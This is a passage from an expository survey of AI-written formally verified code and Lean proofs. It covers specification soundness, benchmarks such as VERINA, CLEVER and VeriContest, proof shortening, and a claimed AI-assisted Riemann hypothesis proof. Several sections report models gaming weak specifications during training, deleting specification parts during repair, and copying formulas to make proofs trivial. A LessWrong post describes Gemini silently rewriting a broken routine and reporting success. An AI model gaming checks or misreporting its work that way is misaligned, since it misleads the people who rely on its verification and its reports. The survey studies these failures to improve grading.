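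The trained model does better when it writes both the code and the proof than when it writes only the proof. When it writes both, it has help from a second model trained to write proofs, which accounts for 4.8 of the 93.5 points. It can also choose code that is easy to prove correct, whereas in the proof-only task it must work with someone else's code. Claude Opus 4.7, tested in the same way but without this training, reached 95.4% on proofs alone and 97.6% on code with proofs.

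Some of the skill the model gained from training on DafnyBench carried over to Verus, which the training never used. Its score for code with proofs on Verus versions of standard programming exercises rose from 17.2% to 36.6%.

The team's highest score was on SWE-Proof, a set of 500 tasks based on reported problems in real Python projects. For each task, the model writes a small Python program with the required behaviour and proves it correct in Nagini. Training raised the share of verified programs on held-out tasks from 56.3% to 100%. In another experiment, the model also had to repair the actual project. It verified 88.1% of the small programs, but only 72.5% of its repairs passed the project's own tests.

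## Software specifications and what verified programs still get wrong

A verifier compares a program only with its specification, so a careless specification can let a useless program pass. Suppose the task is to sort a list of integers, but the specification requires only that the output be in ascending order. Dafny accepts this method:

```dafny
method Sort(s: seq<int>) returns (r: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |r| ==> r[i] <= r[j]
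{
  r := [];
}
```

The method returns an empty list for every input. An empty list has no two elements in the wrong order, so it satisfies the postcondition.

The missing condition is that the output must be a rearrangement of the input. Two obvious ways to write it are still too weak. If the specification only fixes the length, the method can return [0, 0, 0] for the input [3, 1, 3]. If it only requires the same set of values, the method can return [1, 3], which drops the repeated 3. Dafny's multisets record how often each value occurs, so one more line is enough:

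```dafny
  ensures multiset(r) == multiset(s)
```

For [3, 1, 3], the output must now contain one 1 and two 3s. Dafny rejects a program that always returns the empty list, so the author has to write a real sorting algorithm and prove that it keeps every element.

### Soundness and completeness

A specification is sound if every program that satisfies it is correct, and complete if every correct program satisfies it. The first version above is complete but unsound. Adding the multiset condition but writing `<` instead of `<=` would make the specification incomplete, because the correct output [1, 3, 3] would violate it.

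These definitions come from *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025). *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) swaps the two terms, so an incomplete postcondition in *VeriContest* is an unsound one in *VERINA*.

Ye and colleagues also define the terms separately for preconditions and postconditions. Let P and Q be the intended precondition and postcondition, P′ and Q′ the ones under test, x the input and y the output. The following must hold for all x and y:

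| | Sound | Complete |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition | P(x) ⇒ P′(x) | P′(x) ⇒ P(x) |
| Postcondition | P(x) and Q′(x, y) ⇒ Q(x, y) | P(x) and Q(x, y) ⇒ Q′(x, y) |

The direction is reversed for preconditions because a narrower precondition means the program must be correct on fewer inputs. With `requires |s| == 0`, the method that always returns an empty list satisfies even the repaired postcondition. One VERINA task is to remove the element at zero-based index k from an array, so k must be less than the array's size. The precondition k < size − 1 is unsound because it excludes the last element, and k < size + 1 is incomplete because it allows an index past the end.

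### How to test a specification

The simplest way to test a specification is with examples. A postcondition for sorting should accept [1, 3, 3] as the output for [3, 1, 3] and reject the empty list. Xie and colleagues built a tool, Post2Exe, that turns Verus postconditions into ordinary programs and runs them on wrong outputs. It could convert 85% of the postconditions in their benchmark and found 60 that were too weak, although experts had already reviewed the benchmark during its construction. In one problem, the task is to find the first and last positions of a value in a sorted list, and the postcondition accepted −9 and −8 as positions.

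A verifier can also check an example without running anything:

```dafny
var r := Sort([3, 1]);
assert r == [1, 3];
```

Dafny relies only on the postconditions of `Sort` here, so it can't prove the assertion from the first specification, even if the method's body sorts correctly. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) applied this idea to 110 Dafny programs. In some, the method's body verified, but the assertions revealed weak or missing postconditions.

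Another approach is to mutate the program, for instance by reversing a comparison, and run the verifier again. A strong specification should reject most mutants. *Spec-Harness* (2026) gives the example of a Java method that swaps the case of a letter. A model wrote a specification that covered only lowercase letters and required only that the result be some uppercase letter. The verifier accepted it. Out of 33 mutants, the results were:

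| Postcondition | Share of mutants rejected |
|---|---|
| Empty | 0.09 |
| Written by the model | 0.36 |
| Exact | 0.94 |

The empty specification rejects a few mutants because the verifier cannot prove a range check in the changed code. A mutation score is therefore meaningful only relative to the empty specification's score. Even an exact specification may score below 1, since some mutations do not change what a program does. The score is undefined if the original program fails verification, so it does not help with a postcondition that is wrong rather than weak.

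For a task with one right answer, the author can prove that the postcondition determines the output:

P(x) and Q′(x, y) and Q′(x, z) ⇒ y = z

Uniqueness fails for the first sorting specification, which allows both [] and [1] for the same input. It holds once the multiset condition is added, because a list of integers has only one sorted rearrangement. Uniqueness alone isn't enough, since "the output is the empty list" also allows only one output. But if the postcondition allows only one output for each input and a program known to be correct satisfies it, every other program that satisfies it must return the same outputs. The method doesn't work for tasks with several right answers, such as finding any shortest route between two towns.

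### Benchmarks in which the model writes the specification

In the benchmarks of the previous section, the model received the specification. If the model writes the specification itself, the grader needs something to compare it with. *Clover* (2023), an early benchmark of about 60 Dafny programs, tests whether the code, its description in ordinary language and its formal annotations are consistent with each other. This test needs no reference specification, but it can miss a mistake that all three contain.

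VERINA has 189 Lean tasks with hand-checked reference specifications. Its evaluator first tries to prove the soundness and completeness formulas, and uses examples if it can't. In the full task, the model has to prove its code correct against the reference specification, so it gains nothing by writing an easy one.

*CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) sets a stricter test with 161 Lean tasks adapted from HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises. The model must write a specification and prove it equivalent to a hidden reference specification, then write a program and prove that the program satisfies the reference. The references avoid formulas that a computer can evaluate directly, because a model can copy such a formula into its program and make the proof trivial. GPT-4o did this with an exercise about palindromes.

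VeriContest is larger, with 1,006 programming-contest problems in Rust and Verus. The best scores that the developers of each benchmark reported for general-purpose models were:

| | VERINA | CLEVER | VeriContest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model | OpenAI o3 | Several | GPT-5.5 |
| Code | 72.6% | Not scored separately | 97.5% |
| Specification | 52.3% | 1.9% | 57.2% |
| Proof | 4.9% | 8.7%, including the code | 13.8% |
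| Everything together | 3.2% | 0.6% | 6.8% |

Ye and colleagues also tested models built to prove theorems. The best of these, Goedel-Prover-V2, proved 11.2% of the VERINA tasks in one attempt. When models could revise their proofs in response to Lean's error messages, the top score rose to 20.1%. The VERINA and CLEVER figures date from 2025 and are no guide to current models. Sosso, Arora and Spitters ran three coding agents on CLEVER in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026), and the best solved 59 of the 161 tasks completely, compared with one in the original evaluation. The agents also had better tools and more than the 10 minutes allowed in 2025.

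More surprisingly, 80 of the 161 reference specifications appeared to be wrong. CLEVER's developers reviewed and accepted all of these findings. People had written the specifications by hand, spending an average of 25 minutes on each and another 15 reviewing each other's work. In 48 cases, they had made a mistake in expressing the idea in Lean, most often by writing "P and Q" instead of "if P, then Q". For example, a function that returns the largest element of a list should satisfy "if the list is not empty, the result is its largest element". Written with "and", the specification is false for the empty list, so no function can satisfy it.

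The equivalence test had a flaw of its own. It asks whether the same programs satisfy both specifications on all inputs:

(for all x, P(f, x)) ⇔ (for all x, Q(f, x)), for every program f

If no program can satisfy either specification, the two are equivalent regardless of their content. Claude proved two such vacuous equivalences. Thirteen other tasks had a sound reference, but their descriptions allowed another reasonable reading, which the test rejects.

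Sosso and colleagues estimate that Claude wrote a reasonable specification and proved a program correct against it on 151 of the 157 tasks whose fixed parts were sound. This figure is less certain than the 59 because the agents themselves judged which specifications were reasonable, though the researchers inspected Claude's work. The agents also proved programs correct against faulty references, and Claude did so 34 times. Proof attempts alone revealed only about half of the faults.

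*Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (Qian, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks closer to ordinary software, with 100 each in C, Java, Rust and Python. The model has to keep its own specification throughout, and the grader compares that specification with a hidden list of requirements. Across four models, 71.0% of the programs verified without repair, but only 44.1% both verified and had a specification that covered every requirement. Claude Sonnet 5 did best, at about 60%.

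Models also write specifications that are too strict. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) tests specifications with "hacks", inputs that contestants on the website Codeforces write to break each other's programs. In one case, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a complicated postcondition that rejected valid answers, while Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded with a simpler one.

### Do models weaken specifications to pass?

A grader that rewards only verification can favour worse specifications. When Qian and colleagues used a more careful procedure for writing specifications, Kimi-K2.7-Code's Rust specifications covered an average of 76% of the requirements, up from 70%, but the number of programs that verified fell from 91 to 60 out of 100. Repairing the code afterwards doesn't restore a requirement missing from the specification. For DeepSeek V3.2 in C, repairs raised the number of verified programs from 34 to 60, but the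 number that also covered every requirement rose only from 8 to 11.

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, found the most extreme gap when they rebuilt another team's system with Claude Opus 4.7. Dafny accepted 99.1% of its programs for HumanEval, but only 5.3% of the accepted programs had any postcondition. For the rest, "verified" meant roughly that the program would terminate without errors such as reading past the end of an array, so it was a mistake to treat it as meaning "correct". The model was following the example in the system's prompt, which had no postcondition either, so it wasn't cheating.

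The team's own system requires every program to have a postcondition that refers to a separate specification. Even so, 11.5% of its verified programs failed hidden tests on one Rust benchmark and 14.8% on another. The team was testing its own system, so it had no incentive to overstate these failure rates.

Models can also copy a program's mistakes into its specification. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) gave models a plain-language requirement and a faulty C program. The models wrote a well-formed specification that matched the requirement for only about a quarter of the faulty programs. Specifications that let the faulty program pass were less common, but they arose more often because the program had misled the model than because the model had written something too weak. A grader should therefore have the specification written before the code,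 or at least without access to it.

In the Dafny training runs that Tan described earlier, the model exploited weak specifications in the benchmark. For one programming problem, the only postcondition was `result >= 0`, and the model learned to return 0. In another, the specification included a function that computed the required area of farmland, so the model called it. Tan later filtered out tasks whose specifications were unfaithful or trivial, or gave away the solution, leaving 1,149 of 2,334. A language model rated the tasks, so some bad ones may remain.

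There is also evidence that deliberate weakening is rare. *Re:Form* (2025) examined 115 failures of a small model trained by reinforcement learning to write Dafny. In 60 cases the specification was weaker than the reference, in 51 the program did not verify, and only 4 specifications were trivial. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026), models annotated C functions for VeriFast, a C verifier. They preserved the meaning of the preconditions and postconditions in 92% of cases, although only 31.4% of the functions verified. Most of the weak specifications in these studies look like mistakes, but training would still reward them. *From Natural Language to Verified C* (2026) reports that repair improved its results only when the system stopped the model from deleting parts of the specification.

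### Which software has a specification to check

Formal grading works best for software whose behaviour somebody has already defined precisely, usually because many other programs depend on it:

| Software | What the specification says |
|---|---|
| Compiler | The compiled program behaves like the source program |
| Operating-system kernel | Each system call does what its definition says, and programs cannot read each other's memory without permission |
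| Cryptography | The code computes the function that a published standard defines |
| Parser | It accepts exactly the texts that the grammar allows |
| Policy engine | It grants a request only if the written rules allow it |

The specification can be nearly as long as the program. Thakur and colleagues left out an exercise on MD5, a function that computes a short fingerprint of a file, because a specification would have to describe the whole calculation. Proving that a fast implementation matches a slow but readable one can still be useful.

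Some simple programming exercises can't currently be graded by proof because they depend on open problems in mathematics. One HumanEval task asks for the n-th Fibonacci number that is prime. Nobody knows whether there are infinitely many such numbers, so nobody can prove that a program will find one for every n. Another task depends on the Collatz conjecture, which is also unproven.

User interfaces are hard to specify formally because no formula expresses whether people will find a screen easy to understand. Speed depends on the processor, its caches and whatever else the computer is doing, so engineers measure it. A proof can bound the number of steps an algorithm takes, but not how long a customer will wait. Most product requirements, such as showing users relevant search results, are vague on purpose and change once people try the product. A developer can often verify one property of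 such a system, such as that a shop never charges a customer twice for one order, but the verdict applies only to that property.

### What verification costs

Thakur and colleagues cite a figure of more than 20 person-years for verifying the seL4 microkernel, which has fewer than 10,000 lines of C, or around two lines per person per working day. The proof assumes that the hardware matches its model. For the compiler CompCert, slides by the computer scientist Ilya Sergey list 146,000 lines of specifications and proofs, and include the hardware model and an unverified parser among the assumptions.

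Tan puts the usual ratio at between 3 and 10 lines of proof for each line of code. Leonardo de Moura recalled in Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* that verifying a program at Microsoft cost ten times as much as building it, which was worth it only in critical areas such as cryptography. Galois, which sells verification, explains in *What Works (and Doesn't) Selling Formal Methods* that clients want to start with a small project that brings a small benefit, but they first have to pay for specifications, training and sometimes new tools.

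A company can limit the expense of verification by verifying only one component, as Amazon did with Cedar, the access-rule language from the previous section. Cloudflare and MongoDB also use Cedar, but the applications that rely on it remain unverified.

AI has made proofs about small programs much easier to produce. In 2025 the best system on CLEVER could write and verify programs for 14 of the 161 reference specifications, and in 2026 an agent using GPT-5.4 managed 105. There is much less evidence for large systems. Tan's thesis of May 2026 includes a benchmark made from a cryptography library that the messaging app Signal uses, and Tan calls the first results weak. Easier proofs have not removed the work of deciding what to prove. CLEVER's developers spent about 40 minutes on each short function and still got half of the specifications wrong.

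### Bugs in verified systems

*Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects to the idea that formally verified AI code must be free of "slop". Its writers asked an early version of Gemini to test a sorting routine that they had deliberately broken. Gemini rewrote the routine correctly without telling them, tested its own version and reported success. A model that translates software into a proof assistant can likewise fix a bug without reporting it, in which case the proof applies to the translation but not to the original code.

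Another question in the post is how much of the system a proof should cover. A theorem about a C program may depend on the compiler, the chip and, for a reactor controller, the physics of the reactor. Adding all this to the specification makes it so long that reviewing it becomes a new problem.

Using the axiom of choice in a proof that a program is correct leaves the program unchanged, and Lean will not compile a function that gets its result from the axiom. These facts weaken another of the post's arguments, that a model could use the axiom to prove a program correct and so make the result useless to someone who needs running code.

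Studies of real systems support the main objection. In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues at the University of Washington examined three verified distributed systems, in which several computers cooperate over a network. They found 16 bugs, some of which could crash servers or return wrong results to clients. Most were at the boundary between verified and unverified code, such as the code that exchanged messages with the network. Others were in the specifications or the verification tools. The team found none in the verified protocols, which are hard to get right. It also built a tool for testing the boundaries that could automatically detect 13 of the bugs.

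The usual reply to such criticism is that verification still removes whole classes of error, and the best evidence comes from compilers. In 2011 John Regehr's group at the University of Utah published a study that tested C compilers with millions of random programs. They reported more than 325 bugs to compiler developers. They found errors in the parts of CompCert that the proof did not cover, but none in its verified optimization stages after about six years of processor time. Every other compiler they tested had optimization bugs that produced wrong code.

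## Shortening and explaining machine-written proofs

A checker can accept a proof that nobody has read, but people have to read it to learn from it, reuse it or repair it when Lean changes. Proofs written by AI models are often far longer than they need to be. *ProofOptimizer* (Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the AI system Seed-Prover, which solved the first problem of the 2025 IMO with 4,357 lines of Lean, 16 times as many characters as the proof in ordinary language.

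### Why the proofs are so long

A model that earns a reward of 1 for any accepted proof loses nothing by adding a useless step. It might prove n ≤ n·n like this:

```lean
theorem le_square (n : Nat) : n ≤ n * n := by
  have h1 : 0 ≤ n := Nat.zero_le n
  have h2 : n * 0 = 0 := Nat.mul_zero n
  cases n with
  | zero => simp
  | succ k =>
    have h3 : 0 ≤ k := Nat.zero_le k
    rw [Nat.mul_add_one]
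    exact Nat.le_add_left (k + 1) ((k + 1) * k)
```

The three `have` lines prove facts that the rest of the proof never uses, perhaps left over from an idea the model abandoned. The `simp` in the zero case starts an automatic search when citing one lemma would be enough. In a large project, entire theories can be left over, and an agent that doesn't find an existing lemma may prove it again in another file.

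Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis had such problems on a huge scale. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* quotes him as writing, "The Lean is full of garbage obviously, but compiles." ITHome reports that only one of the proof's files contained any comments.

### Deleting what the proof does not use

The safest way to shorten a proof is to delete parts and check it again. Gu and colleagues first run a linter, a program that flags poor code, to remove every tactic that leaves the proof state unchanged. The linter would miss the `have` lines above because each of them adds a fact to the state. A tool has to trace which facts the final step depends on to find those lines.

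The same idea works for a library. A program starts from the main theorems, follows every citation, and marks whatever it never reaches as dead code. Volunteers in the rh-trim project tried this on Alpöge's proof. According to ITHome, they could remove only about 8% of the code, and the trimmed version never compiled.

Some of the other 92% may still be unnecessary. A long detour doesn't count as dead code if the main theorem cites its result, and a second proof of the same lemma doesn't count if some file cites it. The project also found that the final argument took up only 6.6% of the proof, while the rest built the tools for it, including established theories that Mathlib lacked. Shortening those parts requires finding a different proof.

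### Searching for a shorter proof

Gu and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters to shorten Lean proofs. In the reinforcement learning version, the reward is the fraction of the proof's tokens (words or symbols of Lean code) that the model removes, or 0 if Lean rejects the result. For example, cutting a proof from 100 tokens to 40 earns 0.6 if the shorter proof is valid.

Their best results came from a version that had learned by imitating its own successful simplifications, combined with repeated search:

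1. The linter removes tactics that do nothing.
2. The model writes 64 shorter candidates, and Lean checks them.
3. The shortest valid candidate becomes the new starting point.
4. The process runs for six rounds, followed by two rounds with 1,024 candidates each.

For the four IMO proofs, the team used a much larger number of candidates. The results were:

| Original proofs | Average tokens before | Average tokens after | Reduction per proof |
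|---|---|---|---|
| 194 from miniF2F | 334 | 75 | 87.9% on average |
| 75 from PutnamBench | 1,468 | 811 | 57.2% on average |
| 4 by Seed-Prover, IMO 2025 | 22,665 | 11,737 | 43.8% to 53.8% |

The PutnamBench proofs shrank by 57% on average, but their combined length fell by only 45% because the longest proofs shrank by the smallest percentages. Unfortunately, those are the proofs that most need shortening.

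*Lean Refactor* (Lu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) uses a general-purpose model without further training and gives it a collection of 9,237 rewriting strategies, each with an example and a description of when to apply it. One part of the system retrieves strategies that fit the proof, another plans the changes, and a third makes them and repairs whatever Lean rejects. Starting from the same proofs as Gu and colleagues, the system shortened them by 88.4% on miniF2F and 70.4% on PutnamBench.

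The strategies explain only part of the PutnamBench result, since the system reached 62.0% without them. The comparison with ProofOptimizer is also uneven, because Lu and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash with 30 calls per theorem, while Gu and colleagues used a small model with more than 2,400 attempts.

These machine-written proofs were easy for both systems to shorten. Lu and colleagues shortened proofs from four research projects, mostly written by people, by between 20% and 34%. The model in *ImProver 2* (Ahuja, Rowney and colleagues, 2026) removed even less from Mathlib's proofs, an average of 0.016 tactics per theorem, compared with 1.28 in HepLean, a physics library. Mathlib's reviewers had probably removed most of the excess already.

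### What the measures count

"Shorter" and "simpler" can refer to several different quantities:

| Measure | What it counts | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Lines | Lines in the source files | Depends on layout and on whether comments and blanks count |
| Tokens | Words and symbols of code | Treats an obvious step and an obscure one alike |
| Tactics | Commands in the proof | Counts a powerful automatic search as one step |
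| Dependencies | Lemmas that the proof cites by name | Leaves out lemmas that automatic tactics find themselves |
| Modularity | Non-trivial intermediate claims | Does not show whether the claims are helpful |
| Proof-term size | Parts of the object that the kernel checks | Unrelated to how the source looks to a reader |
| Checking time | Seconds, or Lean's own count of computing work | Measures cost only |

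Replacing an explicit argument with a brute-force tactic saves tokens, but Lean may then take much longer to check the proof. Gu and colleagues found several such cases, although 50 of their 75 shortened PutnamBench proofs ran at least 10% faster than the originals.

Whether compile time appears to rise or fall can also depend on how it is averaged. When Lu and colleagues optimized miniF2F proofs only for length, compile time fell by an average of 1.46 seconds, but the average relative change was a 104% increase. Both can happen at once. If one of two hypothetical proofs goes from 20 seconds to 10 and the other from 1 second to 5, the average time falls by 3 seconds, but the average relative change is a 175% increase.

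Choosing strategies that had previously saved time fixed the problem, and the average relative change became a 30% reduction. Gu and colleagues also tried selecting candidates by computing work instead of length. The proofs became slightly longer, but no shortened miniF2F proof ran more slowly than the original.

None of these measures captures how easily a person can follow a proof. Deleting the three unused facts from the example above makes it both shorter and clearer. The shortest version, however, is a single citation:

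```lean
theorem le_square (n : Nat) : n ≤ n * n := Nat.le_mul_self n
```

This is the best version for someone building a library, but it doesn't show a student why the theorem is true. Heavy automation has the same drawback. In one of Ahuja and colleagues' examples, the original proves the two directions of an "if and only if" separately and names the objects involved. The optimized version passes the whole statement to automatic tactics, so a reader has to rerun them to see how they proved it.

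### Extracting lemmas

Dividing a proof into lemmas can help readers even when it makes the proof longer. Ahuja and colleagues illustrate modularity with a proof that the logic system KD is no stronger than KDB. The original proof cites a library lemma and leaves the rest to automation. The rewritten proof shows separately that every axiom of KD is an axiom of KDB and that this fact implies the result. It takes several times as many lines, but a newcomer can see the argument.

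If the same argument occurs in several places, extracting it as a lemma also saves space. A 40-line argument that appears ten times takes up 400 lines, compared with about 50 for a lemma and ten one-line citations.

The number of lemmas is a poor target for training because a model could raise it by dividing a proof at arbitrary points or stating the same claim twice. Ahuja and colleagues exclude trivial and duplicate claims, but concede that their rules don't catch every questionable division.

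### The rewritten proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The two shorter editions that Sernau's team at Anthropic released on 25 November went much further than the volunteers' trimming. Claude wrote all the code and documentation in both editions under the team's direction.

Sernau said he could not reveal much about the method, but ITHome quotes a short description. He expanded the definitions until he had one long, flat proof, looked for parts to simplify, and then reorganized the result into definitions and lemmas. This let him simplify across file boundaries. For example, one file might prove a theorem for five cases when the only file that cites it needs one. Each file looks reasonable alone, and a search for dead code finds nothing to remove, but the four unnecessary cases are visible in the expanded proof.

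Some parts needed new mathematics. Sernau mentioned material related to Vandiver's conjecture, a statement in algebraic number theory. Tidying could not have removed this material, but a different argument made it unnecessary.

The sizes depend on what one counts:

| Edition | Code only | All lines, including comments and blanks | Files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | About 15 million | 17,374,215 | 175,187 |
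| Readable | About 300,000 | About 477,000 | 801 |
| Compact | About 76,000 | About 113,000 | 792 |

Sernau's figure of 15 million lines presumably excludes comments and blank lines, as his figure for the compact edition does. ITHome's reduction of 99.56% compares all lines of the original with only the code lines of the compact edition. The reduction is 99.35% if all lines are counted in both versions, and about 99.5% if only code is counted in both. The difference is unimportant here, but the same mistake could greatly exaggerate a smaller improvement.

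Even 76,000 lines may not be the minimum. A commenter called jychang claimed that, by the time Anthropic published its version, they had finished about 70% of a rewrite in 35,000 lines, using GPT-6.2 Sol on a $100 subscription. At that rate, the whole proof would take about 50,000 lines. But this is only a claim about unfinished work, and the remaining 30% could be the hardest part.

The readable edition has about four times as much code as the compact one, plus guides to navigating it. Its makers evidently did not think the shortest version was the best to read. When it appeared, no mathematician had read the new proof in full, and no mathematical paper accompanied it.

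### A map of the argument

A blueprint is a plan of a proof that lists the main statements and shows which ones depend on which. Authors often write one before they formalize a theorem, but for the Riemann hypothesis, readers had to reconstruct the plan from finished code. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides Alpöge's proof into 14 components and links them to 107 declarations in the Lean files. Its outline has three stages:

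1. **Arithmetic.** The proof builds weighted sums over primes and bounds them from above. The bound is barely larger than √x and holds for every x in certain intervals from Y to Y^(3/2), with Y as large as desired.
2. **Analysis.** A zero of the zeta function with real part greater than 1/2 would be incompatible with these bounds, so no such zero exists.
3. **Symmetry.** The zeta function's zeros come in pairs on opposite sides of the line where the real part is 1/2. Since there are none to the right, there are none to the left, apart from the trivial zeros that the hypothesis excludes.

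For the later stages, the atlas provides separate Lean theorems that take the arithmetic bound as an explicit hypothesis. A reader can check "if the bound holds, then the Riemann hypothesis is true" without the enormous library used to prove the bound. Most of the difficulty lies in proving the bound. The complete proof includes this part, but the atlas mainly describes it from the source code and provides separate checks for only some of the steps.

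### Guides in ordinary language

Alpöge did not attach a written proof, saying that he didn't want a "slop writeup" on such a problem and could not produce anything readable. His claim that a written version ran to 250,000 pages was a joke, as he explained three days after the release. ITHome's estimate that the compact edition corresponds to fewer than 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics has no real basis, because it relies on that figure.

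Michael Rubinstein began a guide almost immediately. The first version, dated 21 November, has 164 pages, and the second, a day later, has 265. He wrote it with Claude, Codex and Gemini, and restricts it to the Riemann zeta function. On his website, Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, explains exactly how far the guide gets:

- It deduces the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, an upper bound for a weighted sum over prime powers, together with two estimates for Dirichlet characters.
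- It proves the two estimates from published theorems.
- It reduces the main inequality to 13 numbered hypotheses in classical language, none of which it proves outright.
- It works through the simplest case in full and lists what remains to be written.

The guide is therefore not yet a complete proof, but its list of hypotheses is still useful because it divides the task into 13 statements that specialists can study separately. Rubinstein also explains the basic argument in 15 steps. According to Root.cz, a central idea is to construct objects that must be divisible by a high power yet cannot be very large. Similarly, a whole number that is smaller than 1,000 and divisible by 2¹⁰ (1,024) must be 0.

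Others have attempted complete reconstructions. Root.cz reports that the project rh-lean-roadmap published a 1,687-page version and the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki a 1,155-page one. AI systems wrote much of the text, and by 1 December nobody had completed an independent human review of either. *The Riemann Handbook*, by tamnd, gives another account, based on a separate Lean repository.

Readers also need to know which proof a guide describes. Rubinstein's second draft predates Sernau's rewrite by three days, so it does not cover the new arguments in the shorter editions.

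### Why the prose has no guarantee

When a model rewrites a Lean proof, the kernel can check the new version just as it checked the old one, but it cannot check an explanation in English. For example, a model might explain the proof of n ≤ n·n by saying, "Since n is at least 1, multiply both sides of 1 ≤ n by n." The Lean proof is valid and treats n = 0 separately, but the explanation fails in that case.

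In a longer explanation, a model could omit a condition from a lemma, cite a published theorem that is slightly too weak, or invent a plausible reason for a step that Lean proved differently. The comments in the readable edition could contain the same kinds of errors, because Lean ignores them.

Linking each lemma in the prose to its Lean counterpart lets a reader compare the two statements. If they match, the lemma is true, but the written argument may still be wrong. Translating the prose back into Lean doesn't reliably expose such errors, because models often repair them while translating. A mathematician therefore has to check the written argument, as with any other paper.

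The shortened proofs' token savings are much more certain than their benefit to people trying to understand the mathematics. Gu and colleagues found that training a model on shortened proofs improved its miniF2F score by about 2% compared with training on the originals, but this result concerns models, not people. Lu and colleagues infer better readability from a drop in dependencies, which they found in 42% to 67% of their shortened proofs. Ahuja and colleagues are more cautious, calling their measures proxies and acknowledging that they did not study which proofs library maintainers prefer.

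Researchers could test readability directly by giving similar groups of mathematicians the compact edition, the readable edition or Rubinstein's guide. After a fixed time, the mathematicians would have to explain why a particular hypothesis is necessary, find an error planted in the text, or adapt a step to a new case. Their answers would be better evidence of readability than any of the counts above.

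## What mathematicians want from a proof besides correctness

Mathematicians and computer scientists argued about the worth of unread proofs decades before AI systems could write them. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), the computer scientists De Millo, Lipton and Perlis held that belief in a theorem comes from colleagues reading its proof, explaining it to others, simplifying it and using the result in their own work, rather than from the written proof alone. This process tends to expose mistakes, and confidence grows. The three concluded that a mechanical proof about a computer program could never earn belief this way because it is too long and dull for anyone to pass on.

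In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), William Thurston, a topologist and Fields medallist, described a mathematician's job as advancing human understanding of mathematics. Early in his career he proved many theorems about foliations, which divide a space into layers. Other mathematicians soon left the field, partly because they expected him to solve its remaining problems and partly because his papers gave them little of the background they needed to contribute. When he later studied three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into teaching his way of thinking, and many people built on it.

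Defenders of formal proof point out that human checking often fails. According to Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI*, errors keep turning up in published papers, and some fields are so small that editors can hardly find a qualified referee. In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*, a mathematician says that checking a stranger's proof line by line takes hours. If the proof is in a formal language, software can check the logic and a human has to understand only the terms in the theorem, which leaves more time to look for ideas.

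### What formalization taught in three famous cases

The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976, using a computer to check nearly 2,000 configurations. Thurston thought the controversy over their proof came from a desire to understand it and had little to do with doubts about its truth. Georges Gonthier's formal proof, finished in 2005, supports his view. It settled the doubts about the calculations, but mathematicians still have no short explanation of why four colours suffice. But formalising the proof did require Gonthier to replace drawings of maps with a purely combinatorial description, which led him to a new combinatorial version of the theorem that a closed curve separates its inside from its outside.

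The Kepler conjecture states that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than a greengrocer's pyramid of oranges. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, and the *Annals of Mathematics* gave it to 12 referees. After four years, they reported that they were 99% certain the proof was correct but could not certify all the computer calculations. Hales then led a project that completed a formal proof in 2014. The work exposed repairable errors in the published text, and the reorganized argument helped him prove two further conjectures about sphere packings.

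The Liquid Tensor Experiment began in December 2020, when the Fields medallist Peter Scholze asked Lean users to check a theorem he had proved with Dustin Clausen. He had lingering doubts because he believed nobody else had dared to look at the details. Volunteers led by Johan Commelin finished the hardest part in about six months and the whole theorem in July 2022. They also found a simpler replacement for one piece of advanced theory used in the proof. Scholze wrote that he learned from the project that his proof works by turning a hard problem about real numbers into an easier one about whole numbers.

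The Kepler case counts heavily against De Millo and colleagues, because a mechanical check succeeded where the social process had stalled. None of the three cases refutes Thurston. Scholze, who gained the most insight from formalization, shares Thurston's view. In IMA's *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics*, he calls human understanding the goal of mathematical research and says he avoids AI when thinking about his own ideas.

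In all three projects, people did the formalizing, and they learned from having to explain every step. When a model does this work, its users may learn much less, though they can still learn about errors. In Head Topics' *Mathematician Claims AI Claude Solved Riemann Hypothesis*, Ken Ono, a number theorist at Axiom Math, describes the company's AI-assisted formalization of the classification of finite simple groups. The project took 24 days and produced 43.1 million lines of Lean. It exposed a problem in a published argument for one key theorem, and the team supplied an alternative.

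### How Mathlib and journals judge formal work

Mathlib's automatic build checks the proofs, so its reviewers can concentrate on whether a definition is the right one, whether a theorem is general enough to be useful, and whether other contributors can find it and maintain its proof. A new proof of n ≤ n·n would pass the kernel, but a reviewer would reject it because the library already has `Nat.le_mul_self`.

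In its contributor guide, Mathlib asks people who use AI to disclose it and to understand the code well enough to defend it in review, so a valid proof does not qualify if its contributor cannot explain it. The rule also protects reviewers' time. If Mathlib's 53 reviewers divided the classification proof among themselves, each would read about 813,000 lines. Even the compact edition of the Riemann hypothesis proof would come to more than 1,400 lines each.

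Some journals publish formalizations as research in their own right. *Annals of Formalized Mathematics*, a free online journal, published Loeffler and Stoll's paper on the zeta function. Kontorovich ran a special issue of *Experimental Mathematics* on proof assistants in 2023, according to the Simons Foundation. Authors in these journals still write an article explaining their choices.

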